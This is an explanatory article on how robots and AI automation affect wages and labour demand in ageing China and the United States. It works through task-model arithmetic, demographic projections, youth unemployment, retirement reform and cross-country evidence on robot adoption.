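# AI-Driven Automation and the Labour Markets of China and the United States: Economic Effects and the Case for Going Faster

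## How does automation change the demand for workers?

Automation is the transfer of a task from a person to a machine or software. China and the United States both have ageing populations, and employers in both countries are using robots and artificial intelligence (AI) in factories, offices, transport and care. People disagree about whether this is good for workers. Some expect automation to fill jobs left vacant by a coming labour shortage, while others expect it to eliminate jobs that people still need.

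The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who won the Nobel prize in economics, gave an early statement of the hopeful view when a dinner companion worried about what robots would do to jobs in China. Kahneman answered that there "the robots are going to come just in time." Ruchir Sharma, then chief global strategist at Morgan Stanley, told the story in a December 2016 Washington Post essay that NDTV republished. Sharma argued that an economy's growth rate is roughly the sum of growth in its working-age population and growth in its output per worker, so when the number of workers falls, something has to fill the gap. The essay also cites a 2013 study by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who predicted that automation would put nearly half of American jobs at risk within a decade or two. Sharma thought such warnings were overdone, because the number of cashiers grew after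 supermarkets brought in scanners.

Kahneman offered no numbers to support his dinner-table remark, and it leaves open whether the new machines can do the work of the missing workers. The cashier example is also weak evidence, because an occupation can grow for many reasons. But scanners took over only part of a cashier's work, which is a good reason to study tasks (the units of work within a job) before whole jobs.

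### Robots, AI-controlled robots and software

Industrial robots are the oldest of these machines. They weld, cut, paint and assemble, mostly in factories arranged around them. When Sharma wrote, there were about 1.6 million industrial robots worldwide, compared with 320 million human industrial workers. Nearly half of the robots were in the car industry, and most did a single task, such as turning a bolt or painting a car door.

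AI-controlled robots use models that learn from data to interpret camera and sensor data and choose the next movement. They may therefore be able to do work in which objects and surroundings vary, such as picking mixed goods from a bin, driving a truck or fetching things in a hospital. Some are humanoid robots, which have a roughly human form and are meant for places built for people. AI software, which has no body, drafts text, writes computer code, answers customers and analyses documents, so the workers it could replace are mainly in offices.

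Evidence about one of these technologies may not hold for another. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, cautions against inferring the effects of AI from studies of robots, because a robot can serve only one workplace at a time, while many users can run the same software at once. The jobs that each technology can automate also differ. Schaal had AI models score about 19,000 tasks from O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. They scored each task on how much people vary in skill at it, how much training data exists, how much it depends on know-how that is hard to put into words, and how large an advantage the brain has over artificial neural networks. By these scores, management, science and engineering are the most exposed to AI, and maintenance, farming and construction are the least.

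Exposure here means the share of a job's tasks that a technology can do. It measures technical possibility, though people often misread it as a forecast of job loss. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) cites estimates from the International Labour Organization and the World Bank that generative AI could affect 26 to 38% of jobs in Latin America, but that only 2 to 5% face a serious risk of automation. The share of jobs counted as exposed also depends heavily on the threshold used. In Chile, Mexico and Peru, it is about three-quarters if the threshold is 10% of a job's tasks, and 6 to 20% if the threshold is 40%.

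The measures also give different results. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) cites work by the economist Michael Webb, who used the text of patents to build separate measures for AI, software and robots. According to Schaal, Webb's AI scores have a correlation of only 0.31 with a rival measure based on AI benchmarks. Schaal's own index correlates much more closely (0.72) with an earlier one that rated tasks by whether GPT-4 could halve the time they take. Both of these indexes used language models as raters, so some of that agreement may come from the raters rather than the jobs.

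### The task model

Economists mostly use the task model to connect what machines can do to what workers are paid. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo give a compact version in *Modeling Automation* (2018).

*Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) models production as a list of tasks. In its example, a smartphone needs design, chip-making, assembly, quality control, back-office work, marketing and transport. The model orders tasks from those where machines do best relative to people to those where people have the biggest advantage, with a cut-off labelled I. Machines can do the tasks below I more cheaply than people, while only people can do the tasks above it. Automation is a rise in I, which moves tasks from people to machines.

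Three effects on the demand for labour follow:

- The displacement effect is the fall in demand when machines take over tasks that people did. The people who did them now compete for the tasks that remain, and this pushes wages down.
- The productivity effect is the rise in demand when cheaper production increases output and spending. Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, spell out the chain: firms switch to machines only if costs fall, lower costs tend to mean lower prices, and customers spend what they save on other things that people have to make.
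- The new-task effect is the rise in demand when technology creates work that people do better than machines. Acemoglu and colleagues give the examples of programming, integration and customer-service functions that recent technologies brought in.

A machine that does a job at a small fraction of the old cost harms wages less than one that barely lowers the cost. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the second kind "so-so" technologies, which are good enough for firms to adopt but hardly cheaper than the workers they replace. They displace just as many tasks but add very little to output, so there is little productivity gain to offset the displacement.

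The effect on workers also depends on whether a machine takes over a new task or gets better at one it already does. If robots already do all the welding in a plant, a faster welding robot displaces nobody, and in the model such improvements always raise the demand for labour. Many older economic models treated all automation as capital becoming more productive, so automation could never lower wages in them.

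The cut-off depends on relative cost, and the better performer at a task is not always the cheaper one. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) points out that people can stay employed even when AI is more productive at every task, as long as their wages are low enough relative to the cost of the machines. This offers some reassurance about jobs but much less about pay, since staying employed could mean accepting a low wage.

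### The wage formula

The simplest version of the model leaves out new tasks and assumes that each task keeps a constant share of total spending. The wage is then

wage = (1 − I) × Y / L

where I is the share of tasks automated, Y is output and L is the number of workers. The term 1 − I is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers as opposed to owners of capital.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers and an output of 100, and machines do 40% of the tasks. Workers get 60 in total, or 0.6 each. If the machines' share of tasks, I, rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and output stays at 100, the wage drops to 0.5, a cut of a sixth. To keep the wage at 0.6, output has to grow by 20%, to 120. Workers then still receive 60 in total, and all of the extra 20 goes to the owners of the machines.

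Suppose the workforce also shrinks by 10%, to 90 people. Output now has to grow by only 8%, to 108, instead of by 20%, because half of 108 is 54, and 54 shared among 90 workers is again 0.6 each.

The 8% somewhat understates how much automation has to raise output. In this version of the model, losing a tenth of workers would by itself cut output by about 6%, to 94, and going from 94 to 108 is a gain of 15%. With a shrinking workforce, automation therefore has to raise output by about 15% instead of 20%.

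With the stock of capital held fixed, the rise in the logarithm of output equals the share of tasks newly automated times the average logarithm of the cost ratio, which is the cost of a worker in those tasks divided by the cost of a machine. In the economy with a constant workforce, automating a tenth of all tasks raises output by the 20% needed to keep wages from falling only if the cost ratio is at least about six. With so-so automation, where the machines save only a third of the cost, output rises by about 4% and wages fall by about 13%.

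Acemoglu and Restrepo reach a similar result in an example where tasks substitute less easily for one another. In that example, automation lowers wages whenever the capital stock is worth between 2 and 6.5 years of output, and the US capital stock is worth about 3. They chose the example to show that wages could realistically fall, and it is too stylised to be a forecast.

If technology also creates enough new tasks for people to pull the automated share back from 0.5 to 0.45, output has to grow by only 9% to keep wages level with a constant workforce. As the automated share, I, approaches 1, workers' share of output in the formula approaches zero. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) simulates that path and finds that wages rise with automation up to a point and then fall, while output does not collapse even where wages do.

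### What the formula leaves out

The simple formula assumes that all workers are identical and employed, so displacement shows up as lower pay and never as unemployment. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), which uses a more recent task model, likewise uses "labor displacement" only for tasks that move to capital while the number of people in work stays the same. In reality, displaced workers often spend time without a job.

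The formula also assumes a perfectly competitive labour market, in which workers earn exactly what their last hour of work adds to output. It leaves out unions, minimum wages and employers with the power to hold pay down. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, illustrates the problem with a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, in which AI assistance raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15%. The firm could use that gain to raise wages, to expand, or to cut staff and keep the money, and we can't tell which from the productivity figure alone.

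The arithmetic above holds the capital stock fixed, which is probably its most important assumption. Automation raises the return on machines, which attracts investment, and that investment raises output further and supports wages. Caselli and Manning compare economies after investment has fully adjusted, with a constant interest rate. They find that better technology raises the average real wage as long as investment goods (machines, buildings, computers) do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Most data suggest they have become cheaper. If capital is in unlimited supply at a constant price, the simple formula also implies that any automation that saves costs eventually raises the average wage.

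The two pairs of economists contradict each other less than it seems. Wages can fall while automation outpaces investment and recover once investment catches up. Neither model includes an estimate of how many years that takes, which is most of what matters to someone in the middle of a career.

### Why ageing matters

A smaller workforce affects the formula directly through L. It also leads firms to automate more. Firms automate a task when a machine is cheaper than a worker, and a scarcity of workers raises wages, so machines become the cheaper option for more tasks.

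Longer lives may also make capital cheaper. In the model in Yango's *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), people who expect a longer retirement save more, which lowers interest rates and therefore the cost of capital. AI pushes interest rates up by raising the demand for capital. Caselli and Manning's hopeful result depends on a constant interest rate, and they accept that a rising one could lower real wages. An ageing society that automates has some protection against that, at least in Yango's closed economy, where savings cannot go abroad.

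Yango also finds that AI raises wages unless it substitutes for labour far more closely than standard estimates suggest. However, this result has limited bearing on I-style automation. Yango's AI shock makes AI capital more productive, which is closer to the faster welding robot than to a machine taking over a new task, and the standard estimates describe technologies already in use. Montes-Rojas and colleagues find that the same fall in the price of AI has opposite effects on regular employment, depending only on whether AI replaces workers or complements them.

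It also matters which workers are missing. L treats all labour as a single quantity, but software that drafts contracts cannot replace a retiring welder. Automation arrives "just in time" only if it arrives in time for each task that is short of workers. A country can have too few care workers and too many junior office staff in the same year, and the size of its total workforce would show neither problem.

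### Who can lose when the average rises

Average pay can rise while most workers lose. If ten workers earn the same, and six take a 10% pay cut while the other four get a 30% raise, average pay rises by 6%. Caselli and Manning say their result allows for a majority of workers to end up worse off, and for demand for some kinds of work to disappear even at a wage of zero. Under their assumptions, though, not every kind of worker can lose. Average income per person is an even weaker guide to how workers fare, because it includes the income of people who own the machines.

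When the model includes several groups of workers, those whose tasks are automated lose first. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the real wages of these workers can fall while total output grows, which is consistent with their American data, in which groups that lost more tasks to automation fell behind in pay. The harm then spreads as displaced workers look for other tasks they can do and push down pay for the people already doing them.

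Governments could tax the winners and compensate the losers, which Caselli and Manning regard as economically simple but politically hard. They also show that all workers gain if people can move freely between occupations, because nobody would then stay in an occupation whose pay had fallen behind. But they are describing people who choose an occupation at the start of their careers. A 55-year-old machinist has much less choice, and an ageing workforce has more people in that position.

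## How short of workers are China and the United States?

China and the United States are about equally old today, but China is ageing much faster. China has the higher median age (40.6 against 38.7), while the United States has more people over 65 relative to its working-age population. Statisticians usually measure the latter with the old-age dependency ratio, the number of people of retirement age per 100 people of working age. Fleck (2026), in *Old Age Dependency*, reports United Nations (UN) projections of this ratio, with 65 as the dividing age. The ratio for 2026 is 29.3 in the United States and 21.6 in China, and the UN expects it to reach 37.9 in the United States and 52.3 in China by 2050.

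*Can Beijing Preserve Growth and Stability amid Rapid Demographic Change?* (Zang) projects that China's ratio will pass 25 by 2029, and *Population Aging and Pension Reforms in China* (Bonthuis, Cao and Freudenberg, 2026) projects that it will reach about 42 in 2041. A straight line between those points gives roughly 33 in 2035. China is on course to double its ratio in 17 years, compared with the 19 years Japan took from a similar level.

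### When the workers go missing

The number of people aged 16 to 59, China's definition of working age, fell by 6.6 million to 851 million in 2025, according to BOFIT's *China’s birth rate fell to a record low last year* (2026). Births fell to 7.92 million from 9.54 million the year before, according to Global Times' *China records 7.92 million births in 2025 as birth rate declines* (2026). The record low in births does not contribute to any shortage of workers today, because babies born in 2025 will not look for work until the 2040s.

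Visic's *USA vs China* tabulates the UN's 2026 population projection by age group, which gives a better idea of the timing. By 2031, everyone aged 15 to 19 in 2026 will have turned 20, and those aged 55 to 59 will have turned 60. The table extends this calculation to later years, in millions of people. It leaves out migration and deaths. Including deaths would make the losses a little larger.

| Five years to mid- | China: turn 20 | China: turn 60 | Balance | US: turn 20 | US: turn 60 | Balance |
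|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 85.9 | 118.4 | −32.5 | 22.7 | 20.8 | +1.9 |
| 2036 | 90.5 | 109.2 | −18.7 | 21.0 | 20.2 | +0.8 |
| 2041 | 73.6 | 92.5 | −18.8 | 19.4 | 21.9 | −2.5 |
| 2046 | 45.1 | 105.5 | −60.4 | 18.6 | 23.3 | −4.7 |

China is losing about 6.5 million people of working age a year, which matches the official figure for 2025. The loss then slows to under 4 million a year for a decade, because children born before births collapsed are still reaching working age. In the early 2040s it jumps to 12 million a year. If robots are to arrive "just in time" in China, the country will need them most in about 15 years.

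The UN's 2024 projections already seem to understate how fast China is ageing. The age groups in the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué of the 1% National Population Sample Survey in 2025* (2026) give an old-age dependency ratio of 23.0 in November 2025, a level the UN projected for a year or two later. The UN also projects that Chinese fertility will rise from 1.03 children per woman in 2026 to 1.06 in 2030, but recent birth figures don't suggest a recovery. Some demographers think the UN's projections are too optimistic for the whole world. Red Star News' *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026) describes a paper, co-written by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, that projects a peak in world population of 9 billion in 2056, whereas the UN expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

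### Why the United States ages more slowly

American women have more children than Chinese women, but too few to replace the population. The Congressional Budget Office, in *The Demographic Outlook* (2026), projects 1.58 births per woman in 2026 and 1.53 in 2036, below the roughly 2.1 needed for replacement. American age groups are also much more even in size. Each five-year group under 65 has between 18 and 25 million people, while China has 122 million people in their late thirties and only 45 million under five.

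Immigration accounts for most of the rest. The United States takes in many migrants, who tend to arrive young, whereas migration barely affects China's total. In 2025 the United States was the 48th oldest of 227 countries. The U.S. Census Bureau's *By 2060, U.S. Population Will Be Younger Than Almost Half the World’s* (2026) projects that it will fall to 110th by 2060, even as the share of Americans over 65 rises from 18.9% to 23.4%.

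This advantage depends on immigration policy, which has changed. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that net immigration (arrivals minus departures) was 410,000 in 2025, compared with an average of 1.1 million a year from 1990 to 2021. Among people without permanent status or a temporary visa, a group that includes those who entered illegally, 360,000 more left than came. The office expects deaths to outnumber births from 2030, so without immigration the population would start to shrink that year.

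Fortune (2026) reported that the US Congressional Budget Office had halved its forecast of population growth over the next decade, to 0.3% a year, and now expects 2.4 million fewer people of working age than it did a year earlier. That is only about 1% of Americans aged 15 to 64, but it is a large loss compared with the labour force's remaining growth. The Economic Policy Institute's *U.S.-born labor force will shrink over the next decade* shows that the labour force grew by 0.55% a year between 2019 and 2024, and its US-born part by only 0.26%. The institute expects the US-born part to shrink over the coming decade, so all of the growth would have to come from immigrants.

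These forecasts also assume that immigration will recover. The budget office expects net immigration to rise through 2030 and to average 1.2 million a year from 2037. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Demographic, Economic, and Conventional Budget Outlook, 2026-2056 (May 2026)* (2026) also relies on immigration, which accounts for more than all of its projected population growth through 2056. If the restrictions of 2025 last, the American numbers will be worse than any given here, though still far better than China's.

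### How much faster productivity has to grow

What a shrinking workforce costs in living standards follows from a simple identity:

output per person = output per worker × workers per person

Growth in output per person is approximately the sum of growth in output per worker and growth in workers per person. Suppose workers per person fall from 0.50 to 0.44 over 20 years. This is a decline of about 0.64% a year (ln(0.50/0.44)/20 ≈ 0.0064), so output per worker has to grow about 0.64 percentage points a year faster to make up for it. A country that would otherwise have needed productivity growth of 1.5% a year now needs about 2.1%.

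Bonthuis and colleagues project that China's population aged 20 to 60 will fall from 840 million in 2024 to 614 million in 2050. The total population is also projected to fall, from 1,419 million to 1,260 million, according to UN figures listed in Statistics Times' *United States vs China by population*. The working-age share of the population would therefore fall from 59% to 49%. If the same share of working-age people work as now, productivity would have to grow about 0.75 percentage points a year faster for 26 years to offset the effect on output per person. This is less than the 1.2% annual fall in the working-age population because there would also be fewer people to share the output.

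The 0.75 figure is an average of a loss that grows over time, and it leaves out investment. In the model that Bonthuis and colleagues use, ageing slows the build-up of capital as well as reducing the number of workers, and cuts China's annual growth by nearly 2 percentage points by 2050. That estimate is for total output, so it overstates the loss per person. They also cite an earlier model in which the loss is 1.1 to 1.4 points a year over five decades.

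The United States needs much less extra productivity growth than China to offset ageing. The UN's projected old-age dependency ratio of 37.9 in 2050 implies that the share of Americans aged 15 to 64 will fall from 64.3% to about 60.3%, if children remain the same share of the population as now. Productivity would have to grow about 0.27 percentage points a year faster to make up for this. The same method gives 0.94 points for China, which is too high because China will have far fewer children. Over the next ten years, the United States needs almost no extra productivity growth. If each age group grows at the rate the Congressional Budget Office projects, people aged 25 to 64 will make up about 51% of the population in 2036, the same as in 2026, because the fall in the number of children offsets the rise in the number of pensioners.

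Simulations by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, give a similar result. At current rates of productivity growth, its members' growth in output per person slows from 1% a year to 0.6%, and only the United States and Ireland avoid a slowdown. The calculation treats pensioners and children as the same, although pensioners cost governments more. Even so, the calculated effect of ageing in the United States is small, which weakens the argument that the country needs automation to offset it. The effect in China is about three times as large.

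### What counts as a shortage

A smaller workforce is not the same thing as a labour shortage, which is a situation in which employers cannot fill jobs at the pay and conditions they offer. Older and fewer customers also buy less of some things, and employers who want staff can usually pay more. Economists look for a shortage in three places:

- **Vacancies.** In a shortage, unfilled jobs rise relative to the number of unemployed people, and they stay open longer. Taken alone, this is weak evidence, because a job that people keep quitting is always being advertised.
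- **Wages.** Employers competing for scarce workers bid up their pay, so pay in the short occupation should rise faster than pay elsewhere.
- **Hours.** Firms that cannot hire ask the staff they have to work longer.

Tests for a labour shortage often give conflicting results. In April 2025, according to the OECD, one in six industrial firms and one in four service firms in the euro area said a lack of labour was limiting their output. Yet wages across the OECD were barely keeping up with inflation. Those firms either could not afford to pay more or did not need workers badly enough to do so.

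The evidence for China is also mixed. Employees of Chinese firms worked an average of 48.3 hours a week in September 2026, according to Now Finance's *【中國經濟】9月城鎮16至24歲失業率降至18%* (2026). Long hours can be a sign that firms are short of workers, but Chinese working weeks have been long for years, and employers may find overtime cheaper than hiring. A general labour shortage seems unlikely, because it would push up wages, and prices with them. Consumer inflation averaged zero in 2025, and the broader price index for the whole economy fell, according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2026).

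One industry could still have a shortage that these averages do not show, and the tests have to be interpreted differently for each of the four industries that people usually name.

The wage test matters most in manufacturing. A Chinese factory whose selling prices are falling can hardly afford to raise pay, so it may have unfilled jobs and long hours for its existing workers while wages hardly move. This meets the definition of a shortage above, but only at the going wage, and a machine is worth buying only if it can do the work for less than that wage. American manufacturers more often complain of shortages in particular trades, such as machinists. The useful comparison there is between machinists' pay and that of other workers with similar training, because average factory pay would hide the difference.

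The two countries probably differ most in construction. China's long property slump has cut demand for building workers, so its ageing workforce won't necessarily leave building sites short of workers. American builders rely heavily on immigrants, and the drop in arrivals since 2025 is close to a natural experiment. If builders are short of workers, pay should rise fastest in the places that lost the most immigrants. But builders may respond by building fewer houses, in which case the vacancies will disappear even though the shortage remains.

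Trucking shows why vacancies are a poor measure of labour shortages. Large American long-haul carriers constantly lose and replace drivers because the work keeps people away from home for weeks. These carriers would advertise just as much if licensed drivers were plentiful. In China, people who lose other jobs often turn to driving and delivery work, so a broad shortage of drivers is unlikely while demand is weak.

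In elder care, the wage test can miss a real shortage. Medicaid, the American public health programme for people on low incomes, pays for a large part of long-term care at rates that states set, so care providers cannot simply charge more to raise wages. Vacancies and refused clients are better evidence of a shortage in the United States. In China, many old people who need care cannot pay for it. Bonthuis and colleagues put the average benefit in the pension scheme that covers most rural residents at about 3% of output per person, less than a tenth of what retired urban employees get. A village with nobody to look after its old people may have no advertised care jobs, so vacancy counts will understate the need.

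### Young people without work

Youth unemployment is the Chinese statistic that fits least well with predictions of a labour shortage. The rate was 17.2% in October 2026, according to TMTPost's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026). It covers urban residents aged 16 to 24, excluding students, who are working or looking for work, so it does not mean that 17% of all young people are unemployed. *China’s Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (Cheng, 2026) reported a rate of 18.9% in August, which equalled the highest since the current method began in 2024. The August peak is partly seasonal, because new graduates start looking for work in the summer.

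Unemployment is lower among older workers. In October, China's unemployment rate was 7.3% for people aged 25 to 29 and 3.9% for those aged 30 to 59. The overall urban rate was 5.1%, below the government's target of about 5.5%, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026).

Expectations and skills explain part of the gap. China has 272 million people with a university or college education, more than the 243 million whose schooling ended at senior secondary level, which includes technical schools. Graduates whose families have paid for a degree will often wait for an office job before taking assembly-line work, and a factory that needs an experienced machine operator would not necessarily want them. The IMF (2025) lists both skill mismatches and youth unemployment as problems for China's labour-market reforms to address.

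The jobs on offer also have drawbacks that their wages don't reflect. Many factory and care jobs are far from where young people grew up, and moving for one can mean worse access to schools and health care because the household registration system, hukou, ties many public benefits to a person's registered home. According to the official survey, 358 million people, a quarter of the population, live outside the city where they are registered. These jobs may not come with a good pension either, since only about 44% of working-age people had effective coverage in an earnings-linked pension scheme in 2023.

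Weak demand probably explains why employers don't raise pay or train the graduates themselves. The IMF describes private domestic spending as lacklustre, and a firm that doubts it can sell more has no reason to hire and train beginners. It can keep its experienced staff, which fits the steady 3.9% unemployment rate among people over 30. If mismatch were the only cause, factory wages should be rising fast enough to show in prices.

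China has 79 million people aged 20 to 24 today, and will have about 86 million in 2031 and 90 million in 2036 because the age groups behind them are larger. For the next decade, then, China's workforce will shrink while the number of young people looking for a first job grows.

### Later retirement

China is also keeping older people at work for longer. In 2025 it began to raise its retirement ages, which were among the lowest of any large economy. Over 15 years, the retirement age will rise from 60 to 63 for men, from 50 to 55 for women in blue-collar jobs, and from 55 to 58 for women in white-collar jobs. From 2030, the minimum number of years workers must contribute to receive a pension will also rise in steps from 15 to 20.

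The UN age groups give a rough upper limit on the number of extra workers. In 2041 China will have about 28 million men aged 60 to 62. The number of women in the affected ages will be between 31 million (if all have white-collar jobs) and 58 million (if all have blue-collar jobs). The new retirement ages apply only to the urban employees' scheme, which covers about half of the people enrolled in public pensions. So the reform might delay retirement for 30 to 43 million people, offsetting roughly five or six years of the present decline in the working-age population.

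The true effect is probably smaller, since some of these people would have kept working anyway. The law also lets people with enough contributions retire up to three years early, though not before the previous retirement age, so a man can still retire at 60. Bonthuis and colleagues, whose model does not include early retirement, estimate that the reform adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth and leaves output 5.6% higher in 2050. That offsets about a tenth of the loss from ageing in the same model. Raising the retirement age to 65 for everyone would add another 3% to output.

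The model also assumes that everyone who wants to work finds a job. That is reasonable for the 2040s, when China will lose 12 million working-age people a year. It is less reasonable for the next ten years, because the reform will keep older workers in their jobs while the number of young people looking for work is still rising.

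## Do ageing economies automate more, and does it make up for lost workers?

Countries that age faster install more industrial robots. The best evidence comes from *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021), which compared 60 countries between 1993 and 2014. There is much less evidence that robots make up for the lost workers, and ageing may not speed up the spread of AI software at all.

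### Ageing and robots across countries

Acemoglu and Restrepo measure ageing as the change from 1990 to 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55. They include UN forecasts for the later years because a robot lasts about 12 years, so a firm buying one has to consider who will be available to work over that time. They compare ageing with the growth in each country's stock of industrial robots per thousand industrial workers.

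The robot stock rose from 0.87 to 5.05 per thousand workers in the faster-ageing half of the countries, and from 0.40 to 1.90 in the slower-ageing half. Ageing alone accounts for about 35% of the variation in robot adoption between countries, a correlation of about 0.6. An extra 10 percentage points of ageing is associated with about 1.6 more robots per thousand workers over the period, after controlling for region, income, population, schooling and the initial age mix. The average increase was about 3. The ratio used to measure ageing rises by 0.28 in the United States and 0.51 in Germany, and Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that this difference explains about half of the gap in robot adoption between the two countries.

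Robot adoption is linked to the mix of ages in the workforce rather than the number of workers. After accounting for that age mix, neither population growth nor the ratio of over-65s to everyone younger helps predict robot adoption. On this evidence, a country whose workforce shrank evenly at all ages would have no special reason to buy robots.

By this measure, the push to automate is much stronger in China than in the United States. Based on UN age groups, about 110 million Chinese people will pass 56 over roughly the next five years, while about 86 million will reach their early twenties. In the United States, about 20 million will pass 56 and 23 million will reach their early twenties.

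### Why middle-aged workers matter

In the model behind these results, people up to 55 (the "middle-aged" group) do the manual production work, and older people do support and service work. When the younger group shrinks relative to the older one, production wages rise, so machines that do production tasks become worth buying.

American data fit this account. The ratio of blue-collar workers to white-collar and service workers drops sharply from about age 50 or 55. In parts of the country with more exposure to robots, people aged 35 to 54 bore most of the losses in jobs and pay, and the effects on those over 55 were mild. So robots seem to compete with the age group that is becoming scarce. Across countries, ageing also increases robot adoption most in industries that rely on this group. A ten-point increase in ageing adds 0.25 robots per thousand workers a year in chemicals, plastics and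 pharmaceuticals, but only 0.05 in textiles, where the workforce is older.

Ageing countries also develop more automation technology. Ageing accounts for about half of the variation between countries in robot exports, and in 2017 Germany and Japan made over 80% of the robots installed worldwide. In the model, ageing and the automation it triggers never lower production wages in the ageing country, because the automation responds to an existing shortage of workers. Wages and employment can fall in a younger country that imports the robots without having had that shortage. The United States is closer to the position of the younger country than Germany, Japan or China are.

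### Is ageing the cause?

A country's age mix could depend on its economy, since young people move to where the jobs are. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predict each country's ageing from its birth rates between 1950 and 1984. Those birth rates largely determine how many people are over or under 56 today, and they were not a response to later robot use. The estimate barely changes. One unit of ageing (100 percentage points) goes with 0.78 extra robots per thousand workers a year, compared with 0.73 without this adjustment.

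Other checks support the same conclusion. Ageing since 1990 predicts robot adoption after 1993, but ageing before 1990 does not. Fast-ageing countries also import more numerically controlled machines and automatic welding machines, but not more vending machines, laundry machines or computers. If these countries were keener on technology in general, or if older customers wanted more automated products, imports of the second group should be higher too.

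The weak point is the assumption that past birth rates affect robot adoption only through the age mix. Countries where births collapsed after 1960 were often industrialising fast, which could have led them to adopt robots regardless of ageing. South Korea, for example, is both ageing fastest and adding the most robots. The reported link survives when outliers are given less influence, though it is sometimes smaller. It also shrinks, from 0.73 to 0.59, when the estimate accounts for each country's initial levels of robots and manufacturing.

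A harder test is whether each country added robots faster in the period when it was ageing faster. The estimate is still positive (0.92), but its standard error is 0.48, so it is only just distinguishable from zero. In the smaller sample of 31 OECD countries, birth rates predict ageing rather weakly, although a test that allows for this still finds an effect.

The authors then look inside the United States, at 722 commuting zones (groups of counties that approximate local labour markets). They have no robot counts for these areas, so they use the presence of a robot integrator, a firm that installs, programs and maintains robots. In a plain comparison with the full set of controls, 10 points more ageing goes with a 1.5-point higher chance of having an integrator, which could easily be noise. When they predict ageing from past birth rates, the effect is 6.5 points, against an average chance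 of 20%.

A reasonable explanation for such a large difference is that Americans move between local areas far more than people move between countries. An area may be old because its young people left a weak economy, where firms are also less likely to buy robots. If so, the American result depends entirely on the birth-rate method, and an integrator's address is only a rough guide to where the robots are. The cross-country evidence is better, but it ends in 2014, before China installed most of its robots.

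### Do the robots replace the missing workers?

A rough calculation suggests that the extra robots replaced only a small part of the missing labour. Suppose the ratio of older to middle-aged people rises by 10 points, from 0.45 (the OECD average in 1990) to 0.55. The middle-aged share of the adult population then falls from 69% to 64.5%, a loss of about 6.5% of the group. If each robot did the work of five people, the 1.6 extra robots per thousand workers would make up for 0.8% of industrial workers, or about an eighth of the loss. At ten people per robot, they would make up for about a quarter. The calculation leaves out other automated machinery that ageing brings in, and newer robots may do more.

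Output per worker is a more direct test because it reflects all machinery at once. Acemoglu and Restrepo measure it for 19 industries in 24 countries from 1995 to 2007. A ten-point increase in ageing is associated with a 1.9% fall in output per worker, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 9% to a rise of about 5%. The data are therefore consistent with automation offsetting all of ageing's effect on productivity or very little of it. Their earlier paper, from 2017, found no negative relationship between ageing and growth in output per person across a larger set of countries.

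The differences between industries are clearer. For each 10 points of ageing, output per worker grew about 16% more in industries at the 90th percentile for how easily robots can do their tasks than in those at the 10th. A simpler estimate gives about 10%. Workers' share of income fell by about 3 percentage points on average. Automation can therefore greatly help a car plant without helping a nursing home, and part of the gain goes to the owners of the machines.

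These figures describe industrial machinery up to the early years of this century. Estimates of what AI could add to growth vary widely. *AI vs. Demographics*, a discussion from the asset manager AllianceBernstein, puts Acemoglu's own forecast at 0.1 percentage points of extra US growth a year over a decade, most other recent forecasts at about 1 point, and Erik Brynjolfsson's at more than 2.5.

The calculations in the previous section imply that, to make up for ageing, output per worker would have to grow about 0.27 percentage points a year faster in the United States until 2050, and about 0.75 points faster in China. Acemoglu's forecast of 0.1 points a year from AI would cover a little over a third of what the United States needs and about an eighth of what China needs. A gain of one point a year would more than cover both, provided that China gained as much from AI as the United States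 and that the gains lasted beyond the first decade. The gap between these forecasts is larger than the effect of ageing in either country, so whether AI makes up for lost workers depends mostly on which forecast is used.

Estimates of how far AI can offset ageing are lower for Europe. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development calculates that, even in its high-impact scenario, AI could supply only about half of the productivity growth that selected EU countries need to offset ageing. The OECD economist Bassanini estimates that ageing would reduce output per person across the OECD by 14% by 2060 if productivity grows at its current rate.

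Only the extra automation that ageing itself causes counts as a response to ageing. If AI would have spread just as fast in a younger country, that country would have had the same gain without losing the workers. Ageing can therefore leave an economy worse off even when automation fully offsets the loss of workers.

### AI, longer lives and the return to capital

In Yango's model, the real interest rate rises by about 0.08% after a rise in AI productivity and falls by about 0.2% after a rise in life expectancy. Wages rise in both cases, by about 0.03% with AI and about 0.14% with longer lives, because the extra saving gives each worker more capital. The two shocks are the same size by assumption, so we can't use these figures to judge which force is stronger in the real world.

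The effect of AI on wages depends on how easily it replaces labour. In the model, 1% more AI capital changes the wage by

(1 − α)s − ρs percent

where α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital (0.33), s is AI's share of what is left for labour and AI together (0.206), and ρ measures how easily AI replaces labour, with 1 meaning that the two are perfect substitutes. The first term is the productivity effect and the second is the displacement effect. Yango sets ρ at 0.5. Ten percent more AI capital then raises output by 1.38% and the wage by only 0.35%, and labour's share of income falls by about 1%. Workers gain, but they get a smaller part of a larger total.

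Wages fall if ρ is above 0.67, which means an elasticity of substitution between labour and AI above about 3. The elasticity is the percentage by which firms shift from labour to AI when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to AI. Yango considers an elasticity that high implausible because published estimates for capital and labour run from about 0.4 to 1.3, and the model already assumes 2. But those estimates are for earlier kinds of capital, which may replace people less easily than AI does.

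The threshold of 3 also holds only if the elasticity between ordinary capital and the combination of labour and AI is exactly 1. Yango shows that the threshold falls in proportion to that elasticity. At 0.6, well within the estimates Yango cites for capital and labour, the threshold is about 1.8, so the model's own assumption of 2 would mean that AI lowers wages.

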